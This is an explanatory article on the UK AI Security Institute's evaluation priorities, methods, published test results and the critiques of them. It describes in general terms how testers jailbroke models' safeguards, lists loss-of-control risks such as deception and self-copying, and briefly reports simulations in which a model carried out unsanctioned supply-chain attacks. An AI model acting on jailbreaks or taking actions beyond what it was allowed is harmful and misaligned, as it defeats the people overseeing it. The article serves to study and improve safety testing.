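# The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation research priorities, 2024–2025

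## The institute and what it means by an evaluation

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and renamed it in February 2025. It mainly studies "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, chiefly the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It also publishes statements of which risks it thinks most need testing.

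The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers announced in April 2023 and backed with an initial £100 million. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the Taskforce and kept the new institute within the department. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), DSIT's founding paper, gives the mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The department assigned the institute to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. By mid-2026 AISI reported funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100.

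### A tester without legal powers

AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes the institute as a "secondary check" and a supplementary layer of oversight. The institute is not a regulator and cannot block a launch. DSIT made clear from the start that the institute would hold no responsibility for decisions to release a system.

The institute also does not certify anything. DSIT wrote in 2023 that the goal of testing was not to designate any system "safe". AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, explained that the science was too young to support confident assurances of that kind. A month later, AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* said that its tests were not "government safety certificates". If a tester draws a dangerous answer out of a model, that proves the model can give one, but a failed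 attempt proves much less, since someone more skilled or more patient might have succeeded.

All of this work depends on the companies' consent. According to AISI, 11 countries and the leading developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed at Bletchley to collaborate on safety evaluations. The agreement was voluntary. *Safety first?* (2024), an essay from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cites reports that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the early access it had requested. The essay argues that even testers with access could usually only send prompts to a model and read the replies, without seeing the training data, and that a company could change the model afterwards. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this to a drug trial in which the manufacturer sets the standards and the regulator has no power to refuse approval.

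The institute has since addressed part of that complaint. By November 2024 AISI had evaluated 16 models, though the count does not separate unreleased models from public ones, and it named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies working with it. But it still depends on companies for access. In September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute prior access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The US government then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold further models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them, a request that a British official confirmed in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. By October a minister had announced that the institute was again testing the latest models, still under voluntary agreements, according to The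 Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Legislation could give the institute the legal power to compel companies to share models, and in November 2024 the institute welcomed government plans to put it on a statutory footing. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) found that the institute still lacked this power.

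### The vocabulary of testing

In the founding paper, DSIT defined evaluations as systematic assessments of an AI system's safety-relevant properties, including its capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The department added that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for release.

The simplest evaluation is a list of questions. The institute puts questions on a subject such as chemistry to a model, and a second model grades the answers, which typically run to between 100 and 400 words, according to AISI's guidance on writing such tests. The grading criteria depend on the question. In a May update, AISI (2024) distinguished compliance (does the model go along with a harmful request?), correctness (is the answer right?) and completion (does the model finish a task, such as a coding challenge?). A high score on one does not imply a high score on another. A model may agree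 to help with something dangerous but get the chemistry wrong, or know the chemistry and decline to share it.

Safeguards are technical measures meant to stop people from misusing a system. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, for instance, or add a classifier, a separate program that screens messages for dangerous content. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four of the institute's experts jailbreaking a chatbot. The chatbot refused a request for help with a weapon, so the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually complied.

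Red teaming is a slower, manual version of such probing, in which experts search a system for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. A red teamer may follow a fixed scenario, checking whether the model helps with each step of a particular crime. Or they may start from a broad aim, such as AISI's example "make a lot of money", and see how far the model can get with it. The institute usually runs each scenario only once, so red teaming gives detail about a few cases but little information about how often something happens.

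Some tests assess actions rather than answers. They are run on agents, which are AI systems that plan and take a series of actions with tools and little human input. A language model produces only text, so it needs a scaffold to work as an agent. The scaffold is software that supplies tools, prompts and error handling. If the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step. The institute often tests agents with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must find a piece of text, called the flag, hidden in a target computer system. These challenges are easy to score because the agent either finds the flag or does not.

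How well a model does in an evaluation depends partly on the tester. Capability elicitation means getting the best performance a model is capable of, by rewording prompts, improving the scaffold or training the model further on similar tasks. Sometimes allowing more computing power is enough. In 2026 AISI reported that standard evaluations cap the computing power an agent may use, and that raising the cap changed both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress at the frontier.

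The institute runs human uplift studies to measure what a model adds to a person's own abilities, which none of the methods above measures. It likens these studies to randomised controlled trials. It recruits people who resemble the users of concern, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, and compares how they perform on a task with an AI system and with existing tools such as web search. If 60 in 100 novices complete the task with the model and 55 in 100 complete it with a search engine, the model added little, even if it sounded expert. The tasks have to be harmless substitutes for the real ones. The studies are also slow, so the institute cannot run one for every risk.

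Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it, with access that the developer grants voluntarily. For example, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair in 2026 that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it, according to ITPro.

A later test illustrates several of these elements. In December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network on which AI agents practise attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that each agent started on one machine with no login details for the target, and was told only to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of an administrator account. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every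 time. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards to measure what they could do rather than what they would refuse. It warned that a better scaffold or a bigger budget could improve the results. The experiment was not an uplift study, because it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

### Four priorities in November 2023

The founding paper contains the institute's first list of things to test. DSIT wrote that early evaluations would "likely" cover four areas and that the list would probably grow.

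| Area | Examples in the founding paper | Planned way of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Help with cyber-crime, biological or chemical science, persuasion, large-scale disinformation and acquiring weapons | Evaluations that draw on experts inside and outside government |
| Societal impacts | Psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation and persuasion, biased outputs, damage to democracy and trust in institutions, systemic discrimination | Tests before and after release, partly from usage data and incident reports |
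| System safety and security | Attackers who break safeguards or exploit poorly protected model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Automated or hand-made attacks on whole systems, and close study of single safeguards |
| Loss of control | Deceiving human operators, copying itself without help, adapting to human attempts to intervene, building more powerful AI | Measuring the abilities that would make these possible |

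"Dual-use" means useful for both good and harm. For example, a model that can explain how a virus spreads may help a vaccine researcher or an attacker. The case for government involvement is strongest for dual-use capabilities. DSIT argued that only governments can run evaluations on matters of national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. That argument does not easily apply to biased outputs or psychological effects, which universities and charities can study too. For societal impacts, DSIT planned to build on existing work by bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

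The areas overlapped from the beginning. Persuasion appears under both dual-use capabilities and societal impacts, because a criminal may use a model to deceive a victim and a conversation with a model may change an ordinary user's beliefs. Loss of control covers both what a system can do and what it is inclined to do. DSIT's main text refers to "abilities and tendencies", but its fuller description concentrates on abilities. Three months later the institute rearranged the list as misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards.

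DSIT also anticipated that evaluators might underestimate what a system can do. It called this the "evaluation-capability gap" and listed work on it among possible research projects. This is the elicitation problem, and it matters for policy because the department wanted evaluations to serve as an early warning system. Warnings would come late if testers regularly fell short of what a determined user could achieve.

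The gap had not closed by December 2026. The institute said its Zero Energy findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The findings are a reasonable minimum for what the models can do, but a less reliable one for what they would achieve against a real company, because the simulated network had no human defenders and a router fault gave the agents a better starting position than the designers had intended.

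### The published documents and what they omit

Five dated documents carry most of the public record of the institute's priorities up to mid-2025:

- November 2023: the founding paper, with the four areas above.
- 9 February 2024: the institute's description of its approach to evaluations, with the rearranged list and summaries of early tests.
- October 2024: the institute's account of what it had learned about testing well.
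- 14 February 2025: DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release that announced the new name.
- 6 May 2025: AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, a much longer statement of research problems and planned work, for which techUK (2025), a trade association, supplies the date.

The May 2024 update on test results and the anniversary post of November 2024 fill some of the gaps. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the institute published its first public overview of two years of testing in December 2025, so the overview postdates all five.

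AISI deliberately leaves these documents incomplete. In February 2024 it said that it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass. That November it added that it could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. In its May 2025 research agenda, AISI said that it was also withholding some of its aims, writing that it "cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives".

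Ranking the institute's priorities by the space each gets in that agenda could be misleading. The institute lists dual-use science as a current risk area, but describes it in one sentence and says the agenda will not cover the details. Dual-use science would therefore rank last, although the institute counts chemical and biological risks among the most serious it studies in the same document.

When a topic appears in one document but not the next, the institute may have ended the work, moved it under another heading or continued it without publishing. An explicit statement is better evidence than an omission, such as the government's announcement in February 2025 that the institute would not focus on bias. A topic's inclusion in the agenda does not show that the institute completed any tests on it, because much of the agenda describes studies the institute hoped to run.

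Secrecy also leaves part of an earlier problem unsolved. In 2023 DSIT complained that most tests of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, where no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. The institute gave the government a way to check the models for itself, but researchers outside government still cannot check the methods and results that the institute withholds.

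## The February 2024 approach and the first published tests

On 9 February 2024, three months after its launch, the institute set out how it would test models and which risks it would test for first. It then had about two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations. It had already started testing unreleased models from leading companies, as its chair, Ian Hogarth (2024), had announced four days earlier in his *third progress report*.

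### Techniques, models and research

AISI named four techniques: automated capability assessments, red teaming, human uplift evaluations and agent evaluations. The automated assessments come first. AISI described them as "broad but shallow", useful for setting a baseline in each subject and for comparing models. Red teamers then use the baseline to decide which subjects to examine more closely. If a model does unusually well on chemistry questions, for example, the institute can ask chemists to test it further.

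The institute planned uplift studies only for key domains. It wanted agent evaluations because a system that can act in the world has more potential to cause harm.

AISI had too few staff to test every model, so it chose models by estimated risk. Its estimates took into account, for example, the computing power used in training and how accessible the model was likely to be. Both openly released and restricted models were eligible. Training compute is a crude guide to danger, since a small model trained on specialist data might help an attacker more than a large general one. AISI said it hoped to develop more rigorous estimates. It published no cut-off for either input, so outsiders could not predict which models it would test.

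The institute chose risks that were significant and plausible, and that it had the expertise to test for, either in-house or through a partner. It might therefore have left out a risk because it lacked the staff to test for it, rather than because it judged the risk to be small.

At the end of the document, AISI said that beyond evaluations it would research "capabilities elicitation and jailbreaking", how models work internally, how to change their behaviour, and new approaches to alignment (making systems pursue the goals people intend). Elicitation and jailbreaking both involve getting a model to produce something it does not produce by default. DSIT had already listed underestimated capabilities as a research topic in the founding paper, but in February the institute still did not describe elicitation as part of every test.

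### How the four areas changed

The February document also gave four areas for testing, as the founding paper had, but the contents differ.

| November 2023 | February 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Misuse | Narrowed to chemical and biological capabilities and cyber offence. Disinformation, persuasion and weapons acquisition are no longer named. |
| Societal impacts | Societal impacts | A list of harms, including bias and loss of privacy, gives way to two topics: how interacting with AI affects people, and which tasks people use it for. |
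| System safety and security | Safeguards | Narrowed to how well safety components withstand attack. Poorly protected model weights are no longer named. |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems | Renamed. Self-copying, deception and building more capable AI remain, persuasion is new, and adapting to human intervention is no longer named. |

AISI narrowed the misuse category the most. It said it chose chemical and biological capabilities and cyber offence because they could cause large-scale harm if left unchecked. In an October 2023 discussion paper, the UK government had divided misuse into dual-use science, cyber, and disinformation and influence operations. AISI kept the first two and dropped disinformation from its list, although one of the misuse demonstrations it described still involved a fake social media persona that could spread disinformation. AISI also dropped weapons acquisition,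 which may matter less because the chemical and biological work covers part of it.

The new definition of societal impacts does not mention bias, discrimination, privacy or democracy, but AISI had not stopped working on bias. In the same document it reported its own tests for bias and said it would build on them, with a particular focus on psychological and epistemic effects (effects on what people know and believe). The emphasis was already moving from biased outputs towards influence on users a year before the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias.

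"Autonomous systems" is mostly a new name for "loss of control". AISI wrote that the UK government's discussion paper had identified "misuse, societal impacts, and autonomous systems", whereas the government had summarised the paper as covering "misuse, social harms, and loss of control". AISI evidently treated the two labels as interchangeable, and it also used "loss of control" elsewhere in the February document. Testers can examine an autonomous system directly but hope never to observe a loss of control, so the newer label suits a testing programme better.

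Deception had been listed under loss of control from the start. Only persuasion moved, from the dual-use and societal lists to a list of things an autonomous system might do to people by itself. This change may only reflect wording. When Hogarth gave the same four areas on 5 February, he mentioned deceiving humans but not persuading them, and the institute is unlikely to have changed its policy in four days.

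### The April 2024 tests

The institute published its first test results on its website on 20 May 2024, just before an AI summit in Seoul. Staff had run the tests in April, according to its *Fourth progress report*. They had tested at least one model before its release earlier in the year, but the institute gave no results from that test.

The April exercise covered five language models that the public could already use. AISI called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and said only that major labs had released them. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the institute declined to name the models or the companies. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) said nobody outside the institute knew whether it had tested the latest versions. Readers therefore could not repeat the tests on the same models or track a model's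 progress in later results.

| Area | Tasks | Attempts | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 83 public challenges for high-school students, 12 for university students and 10 private ones | 3 per challenge; one success was enough | Exact match with the hidden flag |
| Chemistry and biology | More than 600 private questions written by experts | Average of 5 runs | A language model, checked against human experts |
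| Agents | Short tasks (under 1 hour for an expert software engineer) and long tasks (over 4 hours, up to 20) | 10 runs of each short task variant, 5 of each long one | Whether the agent completed the task |
| Safeguards | Harmful questions from a public benchmark and a private set | Results for 1 attempt and for the most compliant of 5 | A language model, supplemented by human experts |

In the cyber tests, the most capable models solved more than half of the high-school challenges. On the university challenges, they could sometimes reverse engineer a file (work out what a program does without its original code), but they made no progress on the other kinds of problem. Cryptography was the hardest category overall.

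The scoring was generous, because a model with an even chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in three tries 87.5% of the time. This is reasonable for measuring a threat, since an attacker can also try again. A bigger worry was that the models' training data might have included solutions to the public challenges. AISI wrote the ten private challenges to check for this, and the models did about as well on them. Ten challenges are enough to detect wholesale memorisation, but too few to rule out a modest advantage from training on solutions.

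**Chemistry and biology.** The questions covered basic and advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and automating biology with lab robots or outside laboratories. Some were written as a novice would ask them, with misconceptions that the model had to notice, and others as a specialist would. For comparison, AISI also gave the questions to people with PhDs or relevant work experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question.

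Most of the models performed about as well as the experts. Green did slightly worse, and Yellow gave incomplete answers more often. Purple beat the experts on some advanced biology questions about devising experimental approaches. Models sometimes invented functions that did not exist when asked to write code for lab robots.

The expert baseline was thin because only two experts answered each basic biology question, and three answered each question on chemistry or automation. The automated grader marked fewer than 1% of wrong answers as correct, but it often disagreed with people about what counted as partly correct. AISI measured this with Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Human graders scored 0.8 with each other and 0.52 with the automated grader. The finding about Yellow is less secure than the others because it depends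 on partly correct answers.

The institute acknowledged that these tests measured knowledge. A model that matches a PhD holder on written questions may not help a novice with laboratory work. The institute said it was running uplift studies to find out whether models do, and developing tests of longer scientific planning.

To test models as agents, the institute gave each one a scaffold that let it run code, enter commands and edit files. The tasks were mostly software engineering. A short task might be to fix a fault on a Linux computer, and a long one to build a web application. An attempt ended when the agent finished or used up its allowance of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The allowance was 300,000 tokens for a short task and 10 million for a long one.

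Purple and Blue completed between 20% and 40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones, although some runs reached early milestones. Green completed fewer than 10% of the short tasks. AISI's account is inconsistent about whether Green attempted the long tasks, and it gives no agent results for Red or Yellow. On short tasks, the agents often failed because of small mistakes, such as syntax errors in their code. On long tasks, they made good plans but did not test their work enough, failed to correct early mistakes, or wrongly concluded they had finished a step.

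A better scaffold might have raised these scores. The institute's own scored 25% on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants, against 32% for the best system. The results are also for models from early 2024, and agents have improved greatly since then. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services the target relies on.

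The institute tested models' safeguards by asking them harmful questions from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and from a private set about capabilities that particularly concerned it. It asked the questions first without a jailbreak, then with a simple one. Some jailbreaks placed the question inside a prepared prompt, and others used a short procedure that a second model could automate. The institute developed one jailbreak for each model on a small set of questions, then tested it on different questions to check that it worked generally.

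Without a jailbreak, most models usually refused, though Green complied with up to 28% of the private questions. With a jailbreak, every model complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. The institute also used harmless questions on similar subjects to check whether the attacks made the models less accurate, and found no substantial drop. This check is indirect because it relies on an attack affecting harmless and harmful answers in the same way.

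This was the firmest result of the exercise because it rests on successful attempts rather than failed ones. AISI said that "all tested LLMs" were highly vulnerable, but its safeguards results cover only four of the five models, omitting Yellow. That may be why AISI said in October that it had published results for four models.

### The area without results

In May, the institute reported nothing on societal impacts, one of its four areas in February. The omission was easy to miss because the government's announcement also referred to "four key risk areas", according to Tech.eu. The institute had split misuse into two areas (cyber, and chemistry and biology) and kept autonomy and safeguards.

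AISI wrote in the same post that studying the direct impact of AI on users was important and that it had research under way. In November it again named impacts on society as a target of its evaluations. This work may have been slower because Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, had joined to lead it only in February, and because studies of how people respond to a model need human participants and ethical oversight. A set of science questions can be used without either once experts have written it.

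The published results were also uneven in technique. They came from automated questions and attacks and from agent tests. The institute reported no uplift studies or red teaming by human experts, the two techniques that provide the most evidence about how people might use a model.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's objection

On 17 May 2024, three days before the results appeared, the Ada Lovelace Institute published its essay arguing that such tests could not show whether AI products were safe. Its researchers had spoken to dozens of people who worked on evaluations in industry, academia and civil society. The technical objections included that a developer can train a model on the test questions or choose favourable tests, and that existing tests are poor at detecting harm to minority groups.

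The main objection was that a model's safety also depends on the product it is used in, the users and the setting. Someone who tests a car engine knows roughly how drivers will use it, but a general-purpose model may end up in thousands of different products. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted the institute to test products in context, alongside each sector's regulators. It suggested starting with AI tools that the government itself was piloting.

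It also called for legislation that would require companies to provide their models, training data and documentation, and would let the institute and other regulators block a release or withdraw an unsafe product. In its view, "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". It estimated that effective safety regulation typically costs more than £100 million a year and suggested that industry levies might have to help pay for it.

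In July the Ada Lovelace Institute published a full report, *Under the radar?* (2024). According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the institute's researchers concluded that evaluations were useful but not enough on their own, and that governments needed to combine them with other tools.

The institute partly addressed the technical objections in its April tests. It kept its science questions private and wrote some of its own cyber challenges, which made it harder for developers to train on the answers. It also chose the tests itself. But it withheld the names and versions of the models, so the public could not tell whether the results applied to the products people were using.

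The two organisations disagreed less about the main objection than it might appear. AISI repeated that its tests did not certify safety, and added that users might cause harms the tests could not capture. In its progress report it went further, accepting that many risks would come from how people deployed a model rather than from the model itself. It responded with a new programme to make society more resilient rather than a plan to test products in use.

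These disclaimers accurately describe the limits of the tests, but they don't specify who should decide whether a product is safe or what should happen after a bad result. In the safeguards tests, for example, simple attacks defeated four models that the public was already using. The institute sent each developer detailed findings about its own model, but it did not report whether any of them fixed the problem, and it had not published a level of failure that would require them to. Nobody had a duty to act on the results, although the institute had described evaluations as an early warning system in February.

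If the tests are as unreliable as the Ada Lovelace Institute believed, a government would struggle to justify vetoing a product because of them. AISI said that the field had "virtually no established standards of best practice". The Ada Lovelace Institute replied that approval powers would help produce better tests, because regulators in other sectors use such powers to set and enforce standards. This is persuasive for a medical product, where a regulator can specify what the product is for and how well it must work, but less so for the general-purpose models AISI was testing, which have no single use to judge them against.

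## The October 2024 account of how to test well

On 24 October 2024 AISI published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which is mainly about how to test well rather than what to test. The institute kept its four areas from February (misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards), though its societal impacts team had also begun to consider criminal misuse and social destabilisation. AISI presented the document as the start of a discussion with other testers, not as firm recommendations. It already followed some of the practices described, such as writing the plan for a test before the model arrives, but other parts, including the capability thresholds, were still ambitions.

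### From a test result to a risk

AISI had started to use risk modelling, which means mapping the steps between a capability and a real harm. It wrote that without rigorous risk modelling it could not turn test results into assessments of risk. In its example, the path starts with certain coding skills and ends with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Along the way, an attacker might have to find a weakness, write code to exploit it, avoid detection and understand the equipment well enough to damage it. A model that helps only with the code is of little use to an attacker who does not understand the equipment, so a high score on a coding test is not enough to establish a risk.

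The risk model also affects how the institute designs a test. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read like a novice's, and AISI suggested taking them from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems. The tests also need to cover the whole path, because AISI had found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cyber security. Where a test had to use a harmless substitute for a dangerous task, the institute planned to work with specialists to check that the substitute was a good one.

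AISI expected risk modelling to be difficult. General-purpose models have too many uses for anyone to list, and the size of a risk depends partly on things outside the model. Detailed risk models often require secret information about attackers and their methods.

The institute wanted to use its risk models to set capability thresholds. It defined these as specific, measurable capabilities that indicate a potentially severe risk and should trigger action to reduce it. A capability might qualify by removing a barrier that currently stops attackers or by creating a new way to cause harm. The institute's eventual goal was to attach a set of evaluations to each threshold and define in advance which results would count as crossing it.

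At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 nations had already committed to developing shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The agreed text named the risks that AI could help with chemical and biological weapons or evade human oversight. In November AISI was still working with industry, academics and other countries on the specific thresholds.

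Setting the threshold before testing matters because a tester who sees a score of 70% could otherwise decide that the danger starts at 75%. But AISI also expected test results to improve its risk models, so the thresholds would eventually have to change. The institute can do both by revising thresholds only between testing exercises.

Thresholds would have set the level of failure that the May results lacked. But the institute acknowledged that it still needed a shared standard for what developers should do when a model crossed one.

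### Three tiers of testing

AISI said one of its main difficulties was doing rigorous work to tight deadlines, especially before a release. Its pilot solution was to test quickly first and spend more time only on models that gave cause for concern.

| Tier | Trigger | Work involved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Light | The start of a testing exercise | Automated tests across many areas | A few days for the tests; 1–2 weeks including checks and reporting |
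| 2: Standard | A relevant increase in a worrying capability, compared with the previous best models | Elicitation by hand, new attacks on safeguards, close reading of successes and failures, some expert red teaming | 1–2 weeks |
| 3: Elevated | A significant jump in capability, or worrying findings in tier 2 | Full expert red teaming and possibly human uplift studies | Several weeks |

The institute described the tiers as a work in progress and an "ideal end state". Testing a model at all three could take a month or more.

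Suppose AISI wants to know whether a new model helps novices with laboratory chemistry. Its staff might decide beforehand that the model crosses a threshold if novices complete a harmless substitute task at least 20 percentage points more often with the model than with web search.

In tier 1, the model answers 71% of a private set of questions correctly, while the best earlier model managed 58%. The increase triggers tier 2. Staff improve the prompts and the scaffold, which raises the score to 79%, and chemists who question the model find that it corrects mistakes earlier models missed. That triggers tier 3, an uplift study with 100 novices. Of the 50 who use the model, 33 complete the task, compared with 20 of the 50 who use web search. The 26-point difference crosses the threshold. With groups this small, though, the true difference could plausibly be between about 7 and 45 points, so a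 useful threshold would also have to specify how certain the testers must be.

Now suppose the same model refuses a quarter of the tier 1 questions because of its safeguards, and the automated grader marks each refusal as wrong. If the refusals fall evenly across easy and hard questions, the score drops from 71% to about 53%, below that of the earlier model. This score doesn't trigger tier 2, so no one improves the prompts, no chemist talks to the model and the uplift study never takes place. The institute has recorded a false negative, because the model is as capable as before.

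When tier 1 wrongly clears a dangerous model, tiers 2 and 3 are cancelled, and the people who work in those tiers are the most likely to notice the mistake. If tier 1 misses one dangerous model in five, that model will go undetected however good the work in the higher tiers is. AISI listed as an open scientific question how far results in one tier can stand in for results in a higher one, and where this fails, for example because of false negatives. It also warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, and ending the testing after a reassuring tier 1 result amounts to making such a claim.

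The institute could lower the risk by setting a low trigger for tier 2, though this would take more staff time. It could also put a few models with unremarkable tier 1 results through tier 2, to find out how often tier 1 misses something. Another weakness is that the trigger compares a model with its predecessors, so a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous level without triggering tier 2, unless the institute also checked each model against a fixed threshold.

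### What testers need from a company

Better access would have prevented the false negative in the example. AISI said that evaluators needed both the version of a model that the company planned to release and a "helpful only" version, one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. They also needed to switch other safeguards on and off and to train the model further. Evaluators can use the helpful-only version to tell whether a model cannot do something or merely declines to, but they still need the release version to find out whether the safeguards work.

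Outsiders suspected that the institute had been getting much less than this. In his June 2024 forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Zach Stein-Perlman inferred that AISI had received only very shallow access to the first version of that model, reasoning that its developer, Anthropic, would have mentioned anything deeper. This is weak evidence, since it relies on what Anthropic left out. His stronger argument was that users, with more time and later techniques, may find dangerous capabilities that a tester with shallow access missed.

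AISI also asked for information and time. It wanted regular discussions with the staff who knew the model best, and the company's test results to compare with its own. It wanted companies to guarantee that they would not log its tests, since logs would reveal the questions.

To get more time, AISI was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are earlier versions that resemble the one the company will release. This would move the work away from the final days before a launch, but the results would be useful only if the two versions were similar enough. AISI said it did not yet know how to define that similarity precisely or how to validate the results.

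In return, the institute offered confidentiality. It used code names for the main companies and for each pre-deployment exercise, and gave staff access to information only if their role required it.

### Making sense of a score

A score means little without a baseline, so AISI compared models with people or with other leading models. It chose experts or non-experts according to the risk model. A test about novice attackers, for example, needs novices. A human baseline also depends on whether participants can use the internet, how much time they have, whether they have an incentive to try hard and whether anyone checks that they are paying attention.

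The institute periodically ran its automated and agent tests on publicly available systems to get baselines. It was unsure how much effort to put into improving each system's performance. If staff spend a week improving the prompts for a new model and an hour on those for an old one, some of the difference in scores will come from the extra work on prompts.

AISI also wanted evaluations to be predictive, so that governments would know in advance how close a model was to crossing a threshold. If a task is too hard for current models, they all score zero and look equally far from success. The institute proposed giving partial points for incomplete solutions, or breaking a task into smaller ones with milestones.

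A simple calculation shows why this helps. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model is equally likely to complete each one, and an attempt ends at the first failure.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing the whole task | Average number of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 11% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 35% | 5.9 |
| 95% | 60% | 7.6 |

Counting completed steps reveals improvement earlier than counting only finished tasks, which shows almost nothing at 50% and then a sudden rise. But real tasks are less regular, and a model may complete nine steps easily yet be far from able to complete the tenth. Testers therefore need to know which step stops the model as well as how many it completed.

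### Preregistration

Researchers preregister a study by writing down their method before they collect the data, which makes it harder to adjust the analysis to suit the results. AISI used a version of this to cope with deadlines. Before staff started setting up a model for testing, they designed the experiments, wrote draft reports and had both reviewed and approved. The plan covered:

- the background, including the risk model
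- the tasks, baselines, scoring and analysis
- the rules for eliciting capabilities
- the overall form of the results, including the headline statements the institute expected to make.

The plan did not fix the final prompts, tools or settings, because staff could choose those only after trying the model. This was sensible, but it left considerable room for judgement, since such choices can change a score substantially. AISI's research directors and external advisers could comment on the plans, but this is a weaker check than public registration, which would let outsiders compare a plan with the published results.

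### The joint tests of November and December 2024

In April 2024 AISI had agreed to test models with its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Before the end of the year they published the results of two pre-deployment exercises, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other on OpenAI's o1. These reports give some indication of what the British institute prioritised when time was short.

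The tests were "joint" in that the institutes tested the same model in parallel and shared their findings. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the Claude exercise was the first time they had published results in this way.

| Subject | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (report of 19 November) | o1 (report of 18 December) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Yes, but the UK withheld its findings | Yes, but the UK withheld its findings |
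| Cyber | Yes | Yes |
| Software and AI development | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards | Yes | No |
| Societal impacts | No | No |

Misuse and agents' skills came first, and societal impacts were missing, as they had been in May. The evidence is limited because the institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025 and had mostly shared the results within government and with companies, according to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It may have studied societal impacts separately, but it did not include them in either published exercise.

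US AISI and UK AISI (2024) may not have tested o1's safeguards because their version lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release, so any results might not have applied to the product. That version also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers adapted their scaffolds to help it recover from errors, but warned that a better optimised version might score higher. AISI had raised this problem with proxy models in October, noting that a tester may not know how closely an early version resembles the final one.

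UK AISI's 47 cyber challenges fell short of its own advice to cover the whole path to harm. US AISI and UK AISI listed nine relevant areas of cyber skill, but in the Claude exercise UK AISI did not assess social engineering (tricking people into giving access), malicious code or knowledge of critical national infrastructure. A month earlier, it had used an attack on critical infrastructure to explain why risk modelling mattered. Most of the challenges were at the two lowest skill levels, "technical non-expert" and "cybersecurity apprentice", and none were at the level of a state attacker.

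In the Claude exercise, the institute went deeper than automated tests by having experts give the model hints on challenges it had failed, or correct it as it worked, to find out how much human help it needed. In one challenge, the model consistently found two of the three weaknesses, but even with hints it showed no sign of being able to exploit the cryptographic one at the core of the task. An automated test would have recorded only a failure, and partial points might have made the model look closer to success than it was.

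This combination resembles tier 1 with parts of tier 2. The institute's part of the o1 exercise seems to have been shallower. The institute said that time constraints prevented it from assessing the limit of the model's capabilities, and that more manual probing would have been informative. It left human uplift studies, which belong to tier 3, for future work.

Both exercises also show that a plan written in advance cannot prevent every problem. US AISI and UK AISI reported that, in the Claude tests, UK staff fixed a few severe errors in the cyber tests after running the full set. They also counted answers as correct when the agent had found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format. These decisions were reasonable, but staff made them after seeing how the model had performed. In the software tests, staff did not run some tasks the intended number of times, and they may have recorded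 some technical faults as failures by the model.

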